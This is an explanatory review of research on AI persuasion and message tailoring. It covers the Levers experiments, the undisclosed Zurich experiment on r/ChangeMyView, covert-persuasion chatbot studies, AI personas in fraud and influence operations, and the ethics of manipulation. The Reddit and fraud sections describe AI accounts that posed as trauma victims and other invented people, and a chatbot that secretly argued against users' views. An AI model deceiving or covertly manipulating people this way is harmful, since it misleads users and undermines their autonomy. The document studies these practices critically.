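Tailoring an AI's arguments to the listener adds little to political persuasion. The most precise estimate is less than half a point on a 100-point opinion scale, on top of the eight or nine points an AI achieves without tailoring. Headlines often make the effect sound much larger, partly because they treat an AI's advantage over human persuaders as the effect of tailoring. The AI may have that advantage for other reasons, so measuring what tailoring adds requires comparing tailored and untailored messages from the same AI.

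Most of this research varies the message but not the source. The main exception is an undisclosed experiment on Reddit, in which AI accounts also invented personal histories.

### Advertisements matched to personality

The best-known evidence for microtargeting is older than today's chatbots. *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, reports on Facebook campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. The researchers wrote separate versions of an ad for different personalities, such as extraverts and introverts, and used people's Facebook likes to find an audience of each type. Ads that matched the audience drew up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or untailored ones. But purchases were rare. In a campaign for a beauty retailer, about 390 of the roughly 3.1 million people who saw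 an ad bought something.

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) objected that these campaigns were not randomised experiments. An advertiser on Facebook picks an audience, but Facebook's software selects which people in it see the ad, favouring those predicted to respond. The people who saw matched ads may therefore have differed from those who saw mismatched ads in other ways, such as how often they shop online. Comparing matched ads with mismatched ones can also exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, because an ad written for the opposite personality may do worse than an ordinary ad.

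In the randomized study *Quantifying the potential persuasive returns to political microtargeting*, Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) first tested which political messages worked best on which people, then gave new participants the message that seemed to suit them. When all the messages concerned the same policy, this targeting outperformed other strategies by an average of 70% or more. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested, and using more than one trait to choose the message brought no further gain.

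### Messages written by language models

Tappin's team had to choose from existing messages, whereas a language model can write a new one for each reader. Two early studies suggested this would work. Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) found that people responded better to political ads that suited their personality, and that a language model could produce such ads automatically. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) reported similar results for messages that ChatGPT wrote about consumer products and climate action. Both teams relied heavily on participants' own judgements of the messages, and people are often poor judges of what persuades them.

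Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested whether tailored messages shift opinions more than untailored ones, in a study with 8,587 participants. To tailor a message, they gave GPT-4 the person's demographic and political details and had it write the message on the spot. Tailored messages shifted opinions by 4.83 points and untailored ones by 6.20, a difference that was not statistically significant.

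In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result with two experiments, one on immigration with 1,862 Americans and one on teachers' political views in the classroom with 1,819. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing position. Some people read a generic message, and others read one that drew on what they had said about themselves earlier in the survey. Two other groups had six-turn conversations with GPT-4, which argued its case with one group and used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that helps people find their own reasons to change, with the other.

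Most versions of the message shifted opinions by roughly 2.5 to 4 points. The tailored message was not measurably more persuasive than the generic one, and the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about two points.

Argyle and colleagues also checked how much the texts differed. Software that groups texts by meaning separated the tailored messages from the generic ones, but one-sentence summaries of their main arguments largely overlapped. The team wanted this overlap because it showed that no version had the advantage of better arguments. But it also suggests that GPT-4 mostly changed how it presented the arguments. A system that found a different argument for each person might be more persuasive.

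### Debating GPT-4

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), by Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, seems to show a large benefit from tailoring. In the study, 900 people held short online debates against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that participants would agree more with their opponent after the debate were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked it. This is equivalent to GPT-4 being more persuasive in 64% of the cases where the two differed.

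This result compares tailored AI messages with untailored human ones, so it combines the effect of tailoring with any other advantage GPT-4 had. Without the personal details, GPT-4's lead over humans was smaller and no longer statistically significant. That doesn't establish that tailoring made the difference, because two effects of similar size can easily produce one significant result and one non-significant result. Measuring what tailoring added requires comparing GPT-4 with and without the personal details, and 900 people spread over several kinds of debate allow only a rough estimate.

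### The *Levers* estimates

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments large enough to measure small effects. In them, 76,977 British adults each talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average, and the team compared them with people who had no persuasive conversation.

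The team tried three kinds of tailoring. The simplest added the person's initial opinion, and their explanation of it, to the model's instructions. The second trained models on earlier conversations labelled with each person's opinion, explanation, and nine demographic and political details. The third gave the same information to a reward model, a second AI that chose among candidate replies by predicting how persuasive each would be.

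On average, tailoring added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an increase of about 5%. No tailoring method added more than one point in any experiment. The table compares tailoring with other changes that *Levers* tested.

| Change | Points added | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to the person | 0.43 | 8.5 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 |
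| Reward model, freely available models | 2.32 | 7.3 |
| Reward model, commercial models | 0.63 | 9.8 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word message (GPT-4o) | 2.94 | 6.1 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 |

In relative terms, post-training, the adjustments developers make after a model's initial training, raised persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and changing the instructions raised it by up to 27%. But the gain from post-training depends on the starting model. With commercial models, which had already been trained extensively, the reward model added only slightly more than tailoring did. Two releases of GPT-4o differed by much more, 3.5 points, so a campaign could gain more by switching to a newer version than by profiling its audience.

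The most persuasive models were those that made the most factual claims. Each additional fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, so tailoring added roughly as much persuasion as one and a half extra claims. This is a correlation across different instructions, but an experiment on conspiracy beliefs, *Just the Facts* (2026), is consistent with it. An AI that had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterarguments did much worse than the standard version. An AI that wasn't explicitly told to persuade, but was allowed to offer relevant facts and counterarguments, did about as well as the standard one.

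When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. Even so, this instruction changed opinions more than tailoring did in these experiments, though tailoring has attracted more public concern.

### The undisclosed experiment on Reddit

Participants in all these opinion studies knew they were taking part in research. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were being studied. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster can award it a "delta".

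The researchers, who remained anonymous, described their method in *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025). Their software selected posts that a model could answer without recent news and randomly assigned each to one of three conditions. In the generic condition, the models received only the post. In the personalised condition, another model first read up to 100 of the poster's previous posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The models then used this profile to write their replies. In the third condition, a version of GPT-4o trained on comments that had won deltas wrote replies in the community's style.

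For each post, the system drafted 16 replies, and a language model chose one through a knockout tournament. A researcher reviewed the winning reply before a semi-automated account posted it, typically about 15 minutes after the post appeared. The accounts did not disclose that they were using AI. They replied to 1,061 posts, but the team excluded posts that were later deleted, which left 478.

| Who replied | Replies that won a delta | 95% interval |
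|---|---|---|
| Personalised AI | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic AI | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| AI in community style | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Human users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The gap between AI and human replies is large, but the comparison was not randomised. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including people who wrote a single line, while each AI reply was the best of 16 drafts. The team reports that the result held after accounting for how quickly the replies appeared, but it may still reflect differences in effort as well as persuasive skill.

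The AI that copied the community's style won about half as many deltas as the other two, but it also ran on a different model, so the style may not explain the gap.

Tailoring raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points, from 16.8% to 18.0%. The experiment was far too small to show whether this was a real difference. If the 478 posts were split evenly, each condition had about 159, and the margin of error on the gap was about eight points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 1.2 points at the usual 5% significance level, each condition would need

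(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.168 × 0.832) ÷ 0.012² ≈ 16,000 posts.

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gap. The middle bracket measures how much the two success rates would vary by chance. The last term is the gap squared, so halving the gap would quadruple the number of posts needed. At the pace of the original experiment, two conditions of this size would take more than 20 years. With 159 posts per condition, the researchers could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 percentage points or more.

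### Invented lives on Reddit

According to the forum's moderators, the AI accounts' false identities also included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. *Can AI Change Your View?* does not mention these identities.

After the experiment became public, the moderators released the AI's comments with Reddit's permission. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) analysed 1,532 of them in *How Far Did They Go?*, using a language model to label the comments and checking a sample of the labels themselves. According to the labels, 42.9% of the comments claimed an identity in the first person, such as a profession, a nationality or a formative experience. Personal experience was used as support in 64.7% of the comments, and formal credentials in only 3.9%.

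It is unclear whether these invented lives helped the AI win deltas. The researchers randomised what the AI was told about the poster but not the identity it claimed. The released comments are not labelled by condition, so outsiders cannot tell whether the personalised AI was more likely to claim an identity like the poster's. Even if they could, comments with moving personal stories may also make different arguments, which would make the effect of the stories hard to isolate. The experiment shows that language models can present invented lives to real people for months without anyone publicly objecting that they are machines, but not that this makes the models more persuasive.

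The researchers told the moderators about the experiment on March 17, 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators informed the community on April 26. Users objected that nobody had asked for their consent, that the forum banned undisclosed AI, and that the software had profiled them and given them false accounts of personal trauma. Some pointed out that the researchers could not be sure the people they were persuading were human. As Jaidka and Ahmed recount, Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", and the company banned the accounts. The researchers' paper was withdrawn, and the study's leader received a formal warning. The university's ethics committee, which had approved the study, adopted a stricter review process.

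### AI against expert persuaders

By 2026, frontier models could out-persuade skilled humans in text conversations without special tailoring. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested the models against laypeople, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional canvassers. The four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for bonuses of up to £1,000.

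The AI shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters, 5.9 more than the canvassers and 8.2 more than laypeople. In a separate test, people could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, even though the canvassers' firm had raised money for the charity for years.

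The researchers instructed the AI to provide information in the opinion experiments, and did not test the effect of giving it a profile of the listener. Its advantage over the debaters seems to have come from replying faster and at greater length. It replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited it to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than debaters who had spent two sessions practising with a coaching tool.

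The human persuaders said that in 71% of their conversations they had relied more on stories, open questions or the other person's values than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so this is only a rough comparison and not an experiment on tailoring.

When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared.

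### Eight weeks of covert argument

In experiments, people usually have to discuss a topic the researchers choose, but someone using a chatbot at home may never bring that topic up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this more natural situation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

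Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. With roughly a thousand people per group, an effect of 0.034 is hard to distinguish from zero.

The covert chatbot had information on which side each person was on, but the experiment did not compare tailored with untailored arguments. The chatbot probably had little effect because the topic rarely came up in ordinary use, or because a few remarks in conversations about other things were too brief to persuade anyone. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political risk, since a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate. The comparison with the open conversation may exaggerate the difference somewhat if participants gave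 their opinions right after that conversation, because its effect would probably have faded too.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that every campaign and intelligence agency can now use persuasive systems, yet there is no evidence of large effects outside studies. This is a reasonable argument against the most alarming forecasts, but it is weaker evidence about small or hidden campaigns, since the Reddit accounts argued with people for four months and drew no complaints that they were AI.

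### Why the results conflict

Studies disagree partly because they use different comparisons. Those that compare a tailored message with a mismatched one, or a tailored AI with a human, tend to report larger advantages than those that use a good generic message as the baseline. The vaccine messages in the partisan role-play experiment were an example.

The outcome a study measures also matters, since people can rate a message more highly without changing their opinions. Sample size matters as well. A small study can report a statistically significant gain from tailoring only if the measured gain is large, so small studies that get published because of such results will tend to exaggerate the benefit. *Levers* found a reliable benefit, while the experiments by Hackenburg and Margetts and by Argyle's team did not. These findings are compatible, because the two smaller projects would probably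 have missed a gain as small as 0.43 points.

The choice of model can also affect the results. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared seven recent models in experiments with 19,145 people. The models outperformed standard campaign advertisements overall, and Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If researchers use one model to write tailored messages and another to write generic ones, they could easily mistake a difference between the models for an effect of tailoring.

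The most important reason is that tailoring can help only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose a campaign has two arguments and an audience of two equally large groups. The numbers show how many points each argument would shift each group's opinion.

| | Argument A | Argument B |
|---|---|---|
| First group | 10 | 7 |
| Second group | 8 | 9 |

If everyone hears argument A, the average shift is 9 points. If each group hears its better argument, the average is 9.5, so perfect tailoring adds only half a point. If the system guesses people's groups correctly three-quarters of the time, the first group's average shift is 9.25 points and the second's is 8.75. The overall average is then 9 again, so the campaign gains nothing from profiling its audience.

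In practice, people seem to respond alike. *Levers* takes its small estimate as evidence that responses to political arguments vary little from person to person. In the contest with human experts, the AI also had a significant advantage in 45 of 49 demographic, political and psychological subgroups, though the size of that advantage varied. As earlier sections described, an AI's guesses about users are often wrong, so real systems would lose some of the small benefit that tailoring could offer.

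Even an AI that has no profile of the user can adapt during a conversation. If someone says they oppose a tax because it would hurt their shop, the AI can respond to that worry. This may be another reason why profiles add so little. The experiments measure only the benefit of knowing about the person before the conversation starts.

Tailoring might matter more when the best choice depends on a person's circumstances. The stock-ranking experiment, in which arguments tied to people's lives had a clear effect, may be an example. A retired person and a young parent have good reasons to want different investments, but knowing their ages is less useful to an AI for predicting which argument on immigration will persuade them. The participants probably also had weaker opinions about three unfamiliar stocks than most people have about politics. But that experiment was small, so its estimate is much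 less precise than the one from *Levers*.

### When one point would matter

A one-point gain would be about twice the *Levers* estimate. Whether a gain that size matters depends on how many people the AI reaches, how long the effect lasts and what it costs.

In an election with five million voters, a campaign might persuade 500,000 of them to talk to its chatbot. If tailoring led an extra 1% of these people to switch sides, 5,000 votes would move from one candidate to the other. The margin would change by 10,000 votes, or 0.2% of the total, which would decide only a very close race. This example overstates the likely effect, because a one-point change on an opinion scale doesn't mean that one person in a hundred will vote differently. In the *Levers* experiments, only about 40% of the effect on opinions remained after a month. A rival campaign could also use the same technology.

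Getting half a million people to talk to a political chatbot would probably be harder than tailoring what it says. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), which examines the cost of persuading voters, therefore counts both whether people receive a message and whether they accept it. In *Levers*, tailoring made the AI about 5% more persuasive, so a campaign could achieve the same total change in opinion without tailoring, and without collecting any personal data, by holding about 5% more conversations.

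A small gain would matter more to a company whose chatbot has a huge audience. If a chatbot with 100 million users changed the minds of 1% of them on some issue, that would be a million people, and no single conversation would need to look unusual. A shop with millions of customers could also profit from a one-point increase in sales. Such companies often hold personal data already and can add it to a model's instructions at little extra cost, so they might tailor their messages even if the benefit were only half a point.

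## Where are tailored personas already used to sell, deceive or campaign?

Companies, criminals and governments already use AI personas, but in most documented cases a whole audience sees the same one. Advertisers choose a presenter to suit a market, and propagandists invent people who seem to come from the country they are targeting. Fraud comes closest to tailoring for the individual, because a swindler can adjust a fake lover or adviser to one victim over many messages. Fraud also does the clearest harm, though official loss figures don't show how much of it came from the persona, or even from AI.

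| Use | Who meets the same persona | Whom the persona resembles |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic presenter in an advertisement | An audience segment | A typical member of the segment |
| Chatbot that carries advertising | Usually all its users | Nobody in particular |
| Romance scam | Sometimes a single victim | The victim's idea of a partner |
| Cloned voice of a relative | One family | Someone the victim already trusts |
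| Fake local commentators | A country or community | Its members |
| Fake journalists and researchers | Editors and their readers | A trusted profession |

### Presenters for each market

In June 2024, TikTok (2024) announced AI-generated presenters, which it calls digital avatars, for ads on its video app. The ready-made avatars are based on paid actors of various backgrounds and nationalities and cover more than 30 languages. According to a guide on Publicnow, an advertiser can filter the avatars by gender, clothing style and industry, then change the chosen avatar's voice, accent and language.

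An advertiser who picks a young presenter for students and a grey-haired one for people near retirement is tailoring the persona to a group, without knowing anything about the particular person who will watch. The advertiser could tailor it more closely to individuals by using software that learns which viewers respond to which presenter. TikTok's announcement describes only the choice of presenters, not a presenter that changes with each viewer.

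There is little evidence that these avatars sell more. TikTok's announcement cites a figure that 58% of its users are more likely to trust a brand after learning about it from a TikTok creator, but this concerns human creators and measures what people say about trust, not what they buy. Before the launch, the avatars had reportedly produced fewer sales than human influencers, according to MediaPost's *TikTok Expands Symphony Ad Suite With Digital Avatars, AI Language Dubbing*. Synthetic video has improved a lot since then, so that result may be out of date. A vendor's conversion rate (the share of viewers who go on to buy) would not settle the question either, unless the vendor had randomly assigned viewers to see the same script from a matched or unmatched presenter.

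In telephone sales, the operator of a voice agent (software that holds spoken conversations with callers) can similarly choose a voice to suit the customers. Accent conversion software alters a human agent's pronunciation during the call, so that a worker in Manila can sound American to a customer in Ohio. If every customer hears the same American accent, the persona is tailored to the market rather than to each caller. Choosing an accent for each caller would be harder, because the general-purpose voice systems described earlier were poor at recognising accents, though a company could base the choice on the area code. Accent conversion can also make speech easier to follow, so higher sales would not prove that customers prefer people who sound like them.

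### Chatbots that carry advertising

A general-purpose chatbot can tailor a persona to one person more easily than an advertisement can, because it may remember what the user has told it and can adjust to each reply. Companies that own chatbots increasingly have a commercial reason to try this. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) describes how advertising spread through these products. The search company Perplexity began experimenting with ads in 2024, and Microsoft added them to Copilot a few months later. Google's AI Mode and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus also carry ads. On January 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would soon test ads in the free version of ChatGPT, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called combining ads and AI "unsettling".

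Advertising doesn't require a tailored persona. A chatbot can show new parents an ad for prams without talking like a parent itself. None of the companies' moves into advertising shows that they tailor personas to their users.

Companies could profit from a persona even if it never changed what anyone bought. In the field experiment on Agnes AI, a warm persona led new users to send more messages and come back more often. A company that earns money from ads can show more of them when people talk for longer, so it might adapt its chatbot's manner to each user purely to increase use. As a side effect, users would hear the sales pitch from a chatbot they like more.

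### Fraud

Affinity fraud is a swindle that exploits membership of a group, such as a church or an immigrant community. The swindler belongs to the group or pretends to, and relies on its members to trust one another and recommend the investment to their friends. Of the criminal uses of tailored personas, it best fits the theory of source similarity. AI makes part of it easier, since a language model can write in a community's vocabulary and invent a suitable family history. But much of the swindler's credibility comes from real people who have already been taken in. A synthetic persona has no relatives in the community, and a victim who asks around may find that nobody has met it.

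Some of the fraud that AI companies have documented uses personas that persuade through apparent authority rather than similarity to the target. WPTV reported that OpenAI found scam operations, apparently based in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, that used ChatGPT to build fake investment websites and create personas of financial advisers. Michael Flossman, who leads OpenAI's threat intelligence engineering team, said the company saw "incremental efficiency gains, not new capabilities" in the cases it disrupted.

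Romance scams leave more room for individual tailoring. The victim talks to the supposed partner for weeks or months and keeps revealing details that the swindler can use. If a widower mentions his faith, for example, the swindler may claim to be a devout widow. Human swindlers have always been able to do this, but only with as many victims as they had time to write to. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes case studies of romance scams, including an operation it named "Date Bait". Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a network of fake dating apps designed to defraud their users. Anthropic selected its cases for being notable and new, so they don't show how common such schemes are.

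A cloned voice of a relative is even more specific to the victim, but it works by impersonating someone the victim knows rather than by resembling the victim. A mother who hears her son's voice begging for bail money, for example, responds because she believes it is him. The experiments on voices like the listener's own therefore provide little evidence about this kind of fraud.

The best loss figures come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, or IC3, which collects reports from victims. In 2025 it recorded these losses:

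| Complaints | Reported loss | Does the figure isolate AI? |
|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | $20.9 billion | No |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | No |
| Confidence and romance fraud | $929 million | No |
| Complaints that refer to AI | $893 million | Only roughly |

Affinity fraud is not among the ten costliest categories on IC3's list. Most of it probably falls under investment fraud, which also includes many schemes that involve no shared identity. Older people lost $584 million to confidence and romance fraud, according to Techlicious, or nearly two-thirds of the category's total.

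The 2025 data were the first to include a figure for AI. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) reports 22,364 complaints and describes schemes that used fake social media profiles, cloned voices, forged identity documents and videos of public figures or loved ones. This figure should not be added to the other rows, because IC3 can apply the AI label to a complaint of any type. Based on the totals PPC Land reports, these complaints made up about 2% of the roughly one million that IC3 received and 4% of the money lost. The average loss was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. Criminals may use AI more in the kinds of fraud that were already lucrative, so AI itself may not account for all of the difference.

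SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026) calls the figure "a floor, not a ceiling". The true total is probably higher, since many victims cannot tell that a machine wrote the messages, and many never complain. But the figure isn't a strict minimum, because some victims may wrongly suspect AI and others may mention it because the fake investment was in an AI company. Even a perfect count of AI-assisted fraud would include money that victims would have lost to a human swindler anyway, and there is no comparison group to show how much. The losses do reflect real behaviour, unlike most of the outcomes in experiments.

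### Invented locals

Covert influence operations often rely on people who appear to belong to the audience. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes operators who probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They prompted ChatGPT in Chinese to write comments in which they posed as Americans from various backgrounds. In many of the comments, they complained that data centres were raising ordinary families' electricity bills. One internal work report stressed the need for trustworthy, everyday personas on Facebook, built up with posts about lifestyle and current affairs.

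Part of this operation came unusually close to tailoring personas to one individual. The operators posed as Chinese immigrants living in the United States, including students, mothers, clerks and investors. They planned to use these personas to encourage a former Chinese police officer, who had also immigrated to the United States, to speak publicly about the failures of American policy. OpenAI considered the tactic new, but reported no sign that it had worked.

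OpenAI rates such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6 and measures how far material spreads beyond the accounts that first posted it. It found no evidence that this operation had spread meaningfully beyond its own activity. In the same report, it gave the lowest rating, category 1, to a second Chinese campaign, which criticised American tariffs and whose posts mostly drew little or no response. An earlier network from China, which OpenAI called "Nine-emdash Line", reached category 2. It posted on several platforms, but OpenAI found that the only replies often came from the network's own accounts. OpenAI described its personas as "clearly coordinated and not sophisticated".

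Two operations that OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 reached much further. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company rated a Russian operation 5 and an Iranian one 4, when few earlier operations had rated above 2. The Russian operation, "Dark Clark", was named after Mia Clark, an invented woman who supposedly led a Latin American think tank called the Social Research Center. The operation mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. OpenAI called it the most complex front identity it had disrupted in two and a half years.

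But much of the centre's local credibility came from real people. Its employees in Latin America produced most of its original content and, as far as OpenAI could tell, did not know that they worked for Russians. *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* (Lautman, 2026) describes how the operatives also impersonated government officials and tricked schools into holding events that could be used as propaganda. The invented director was only one part of the scheme, and AI personas might have achieved much less without the staff.

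Some of the group's fabrications also used the voice of a supposed insider. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, it released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to declare an emergency and cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government's denial shows that the recording worried officials, but not how many people believed it or acted on it.

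The Iranian operation used at least seven invented journalists to place almost 100 articles with about a dozen small and medium-sized outlets. The personas convinced real editors to publish the articles, but readers reacted much less, and many of the articles drew few comments. The personas may not have needed to resemble the people they targeted, since an editor who receives a usable article cares more about whether the writer seems to be a journalist.

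Other operations sell personas as a service. Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas* describes a network that ran more than 100 personas on Facebook and X to promote its clients' political views. The personas interacted with thousands of genuine accounts, but this doesn't show that they persuaded anyone. DiResta (2026) concludes in *Production, Persuasion, and Power* that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns, but that it remains unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

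### The missing effects

Campaigns and intelligence agencies haven't moved opinion on a large scale with AI, which is surprising given how persuasive it is in experiments. In the studies by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems beat champion debaters and raised about three times as much money as professional canvassers.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. Researchers pay people to talk to a chatbot, but a campaign has to find people who are willing. According to 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in the journal *Science*, only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. Using AI still saves money, but the cost of reaching people removes much of the advantage. Simon cites an estimate by Chen and Kalla's team that AI persuasion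 costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional methods.

Tadepalli looked for effects in the 2026 American midterm elections. One campaign used chatbots to canvass voters by text message, and 1.7% of the people it contacted replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed in the conversation for an hour or more, which is 170 to 340 of every 100,000 people contacted.

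These numbers are compatible with strong effects in the laboratory. Suppose that everyone who replied shifted by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, the average effect of an untailored AI in the *Levers* experiments. Averaged over everyone the campaign had texted, the shift would be

0.017 × 8.5 ≈ 0.14 points.

No opinion poll could detect a change that small. A persona that made the chatbot 5% more persuasive would add less than a hundredth of a point, while one that doubled the reply rate would double the effect. So if resemblance matters in campaigns, it may matter most by getting more people to reply, which most of the experiments on matching didn't measure.

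Tadepalli's other evidence from the election is weaker. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans, who did about 90% of this spending, lost badly. But these advertisements didn't involve conversation with an AI, and each may have looked the same to everyone who saw it. Tadepalli also points out that polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, whereas effective Republican messaging should have produced a late swing the other way. This is evidence against a very large effect, but a smaller one could easily be hidden by other causes of polling error. The polls would also have already included any voters whom the ads had persuaded earlier.

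On influence operations, Tadepalli relies on OpenAI's first report on the subject, in which none of the five campaigns scored above 2 on the Breakout Scale. Some later campaigns have scored higher, including those involving "Dark Clark" and the invented Iranian journalists. These scores don't refute Tadepalli's main argument, though, because the scale measures reach, and an operation can reach many people without persuading them.

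A more serious reply to the sceptics is that covert, individual tailoring would leave few public traces. Anyone can collect evidence of a fake account that posts on X, but only the recipient sees a private conversation, and they may not know it was unusual. Even the AI accounts on Reddit, which argued in public, did so for four months before their creators revealed them. AI companies can also monitor only their own systems. OpenAI noted in its June 2026 report that China's strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese models that operators run on their own computers, where no American company can see the output.

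This reply has some force, but it explains less than it seems to. Secrecy can hide why people changed their votes, but if tailored personas were moving millions of votes, the change would still show up in the count. Fraud also takes place in private messages, yet people file a million complaints about it a year. A lack of traces is also what we would expect if hardly anybody were using covert tailoring, so it isn't evidence that somebody is. The reply is strongest for small effects and for influence that the target never discovers. People eventually notice that they have lost their savings, but they probably won't notice that they were influenced to change their mind about a tariff or buy a slightly worse insurance policy.

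In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) takes a position between the two sides, placing AI's persuasive ability, broadly defined, between that of an ordinary person and that of a typical professional. Linch gives the lack of visible effects more weight than the experiments, but also argues that experiments may underestimate persuaders who are willing to lie. In an OpenAI test, paid raters placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human ones. The AI accounts in the Reddit experiment, which invented life stories, reached the 98th percentile of real users. Lying may not explain the difference, because the two tests used different judges and the Reddit system picked the best of 16 drafts for each reply.

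Simon's point about attention applies least to chatbots that people already use every day. A political campaign has to interrupt people, but someone who asks an assistant which pram or pension to choose already wants an answer. The eight-week experiment with a covertly persuasive chatbot found little effect on political views, probably in part because politics rarely came up. Shopping may come up far more often. If an everyday assistant adapted its persona to sell, the first evidence would be in its owner's records, which outsiders usually cannot see.

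## When does adapting to a user become manipulation?

On most philosophical accounts, adapting to a user becomes manipulation when it works by deceiving them, as an invented life story can. Most adaptation deceives nobody. A doctor speaks a patient's language and a teacher uses shorter words with a child to help them understand, and a driver picks a familiar satnav voice because it is more pleasant to use. The accounts disagree about cases in between, such as an assistant that quietly takes on a customer's accent because customers then buy more.

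### Why people adjust to each other

Communication accommodation theory, which the social psychologist Howard Giles and colleagues began to develop in the 1970s, describes how people come to speak more or less like the person they are talking to. They may converge, or become more alike, in accent, vocabulary, loudness, pause length and how much they reveal about themselves. People converge to win approval and to be easier to understand, and the person with less power usually does more of it. A job applicant is more likely to pick up the interviewer's phrases than the other way round. Speakers can also stress a difference, as a young lecturer might by talking formally to students of nearly the same age.

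How people react when a speaker adapts to them depends partly on the motive they see behind it. In one Canadian experiment, French speakers responded warmly to an English speaker who switched to French if they thought the speaker wanted to break down cultural barriers, but less warmly if they thought the situation had forced the switch. Customers who see a chatbot's local accent as a sales technique should therefore like it less than customers who think it is there to help them.

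Speakers can also adjust too much. Some people use baby talk with an alert 85-year-old or shout at someone who is blind. They usually mean well, but they are responding to a stereotype, and the listener feels patronised. Imitating someone's dialect can come across as mockery. A chatbot that guessed a user's background from a few words and replied in thick dialect could cause the same offence, even if it guessed correctly.

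But resentment is an unreliable sign of manipulation. People resent clumsy adjustments by someone who meant well, and they can't resent skilful manipulation that they never notice.

### What counts as manipulation

Philosophers disagree about how to define manipulation, but one influential account treats it as hidden influence. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting their weaknesses as decision-makers. Their longer article *Online Manipulation* (2019) discusses messages that Uber sent to drivers who tried to stop work, such as one telling a driver that another $10 would bring the shift's earnings to $330. Drivers could read the message but might not have realised that it exploited people's tendency to keep going until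 they reach a goal, even an arbitrary one. Similarly, a user hears an assistant's voice but may not know that software chose it to match her own voice.

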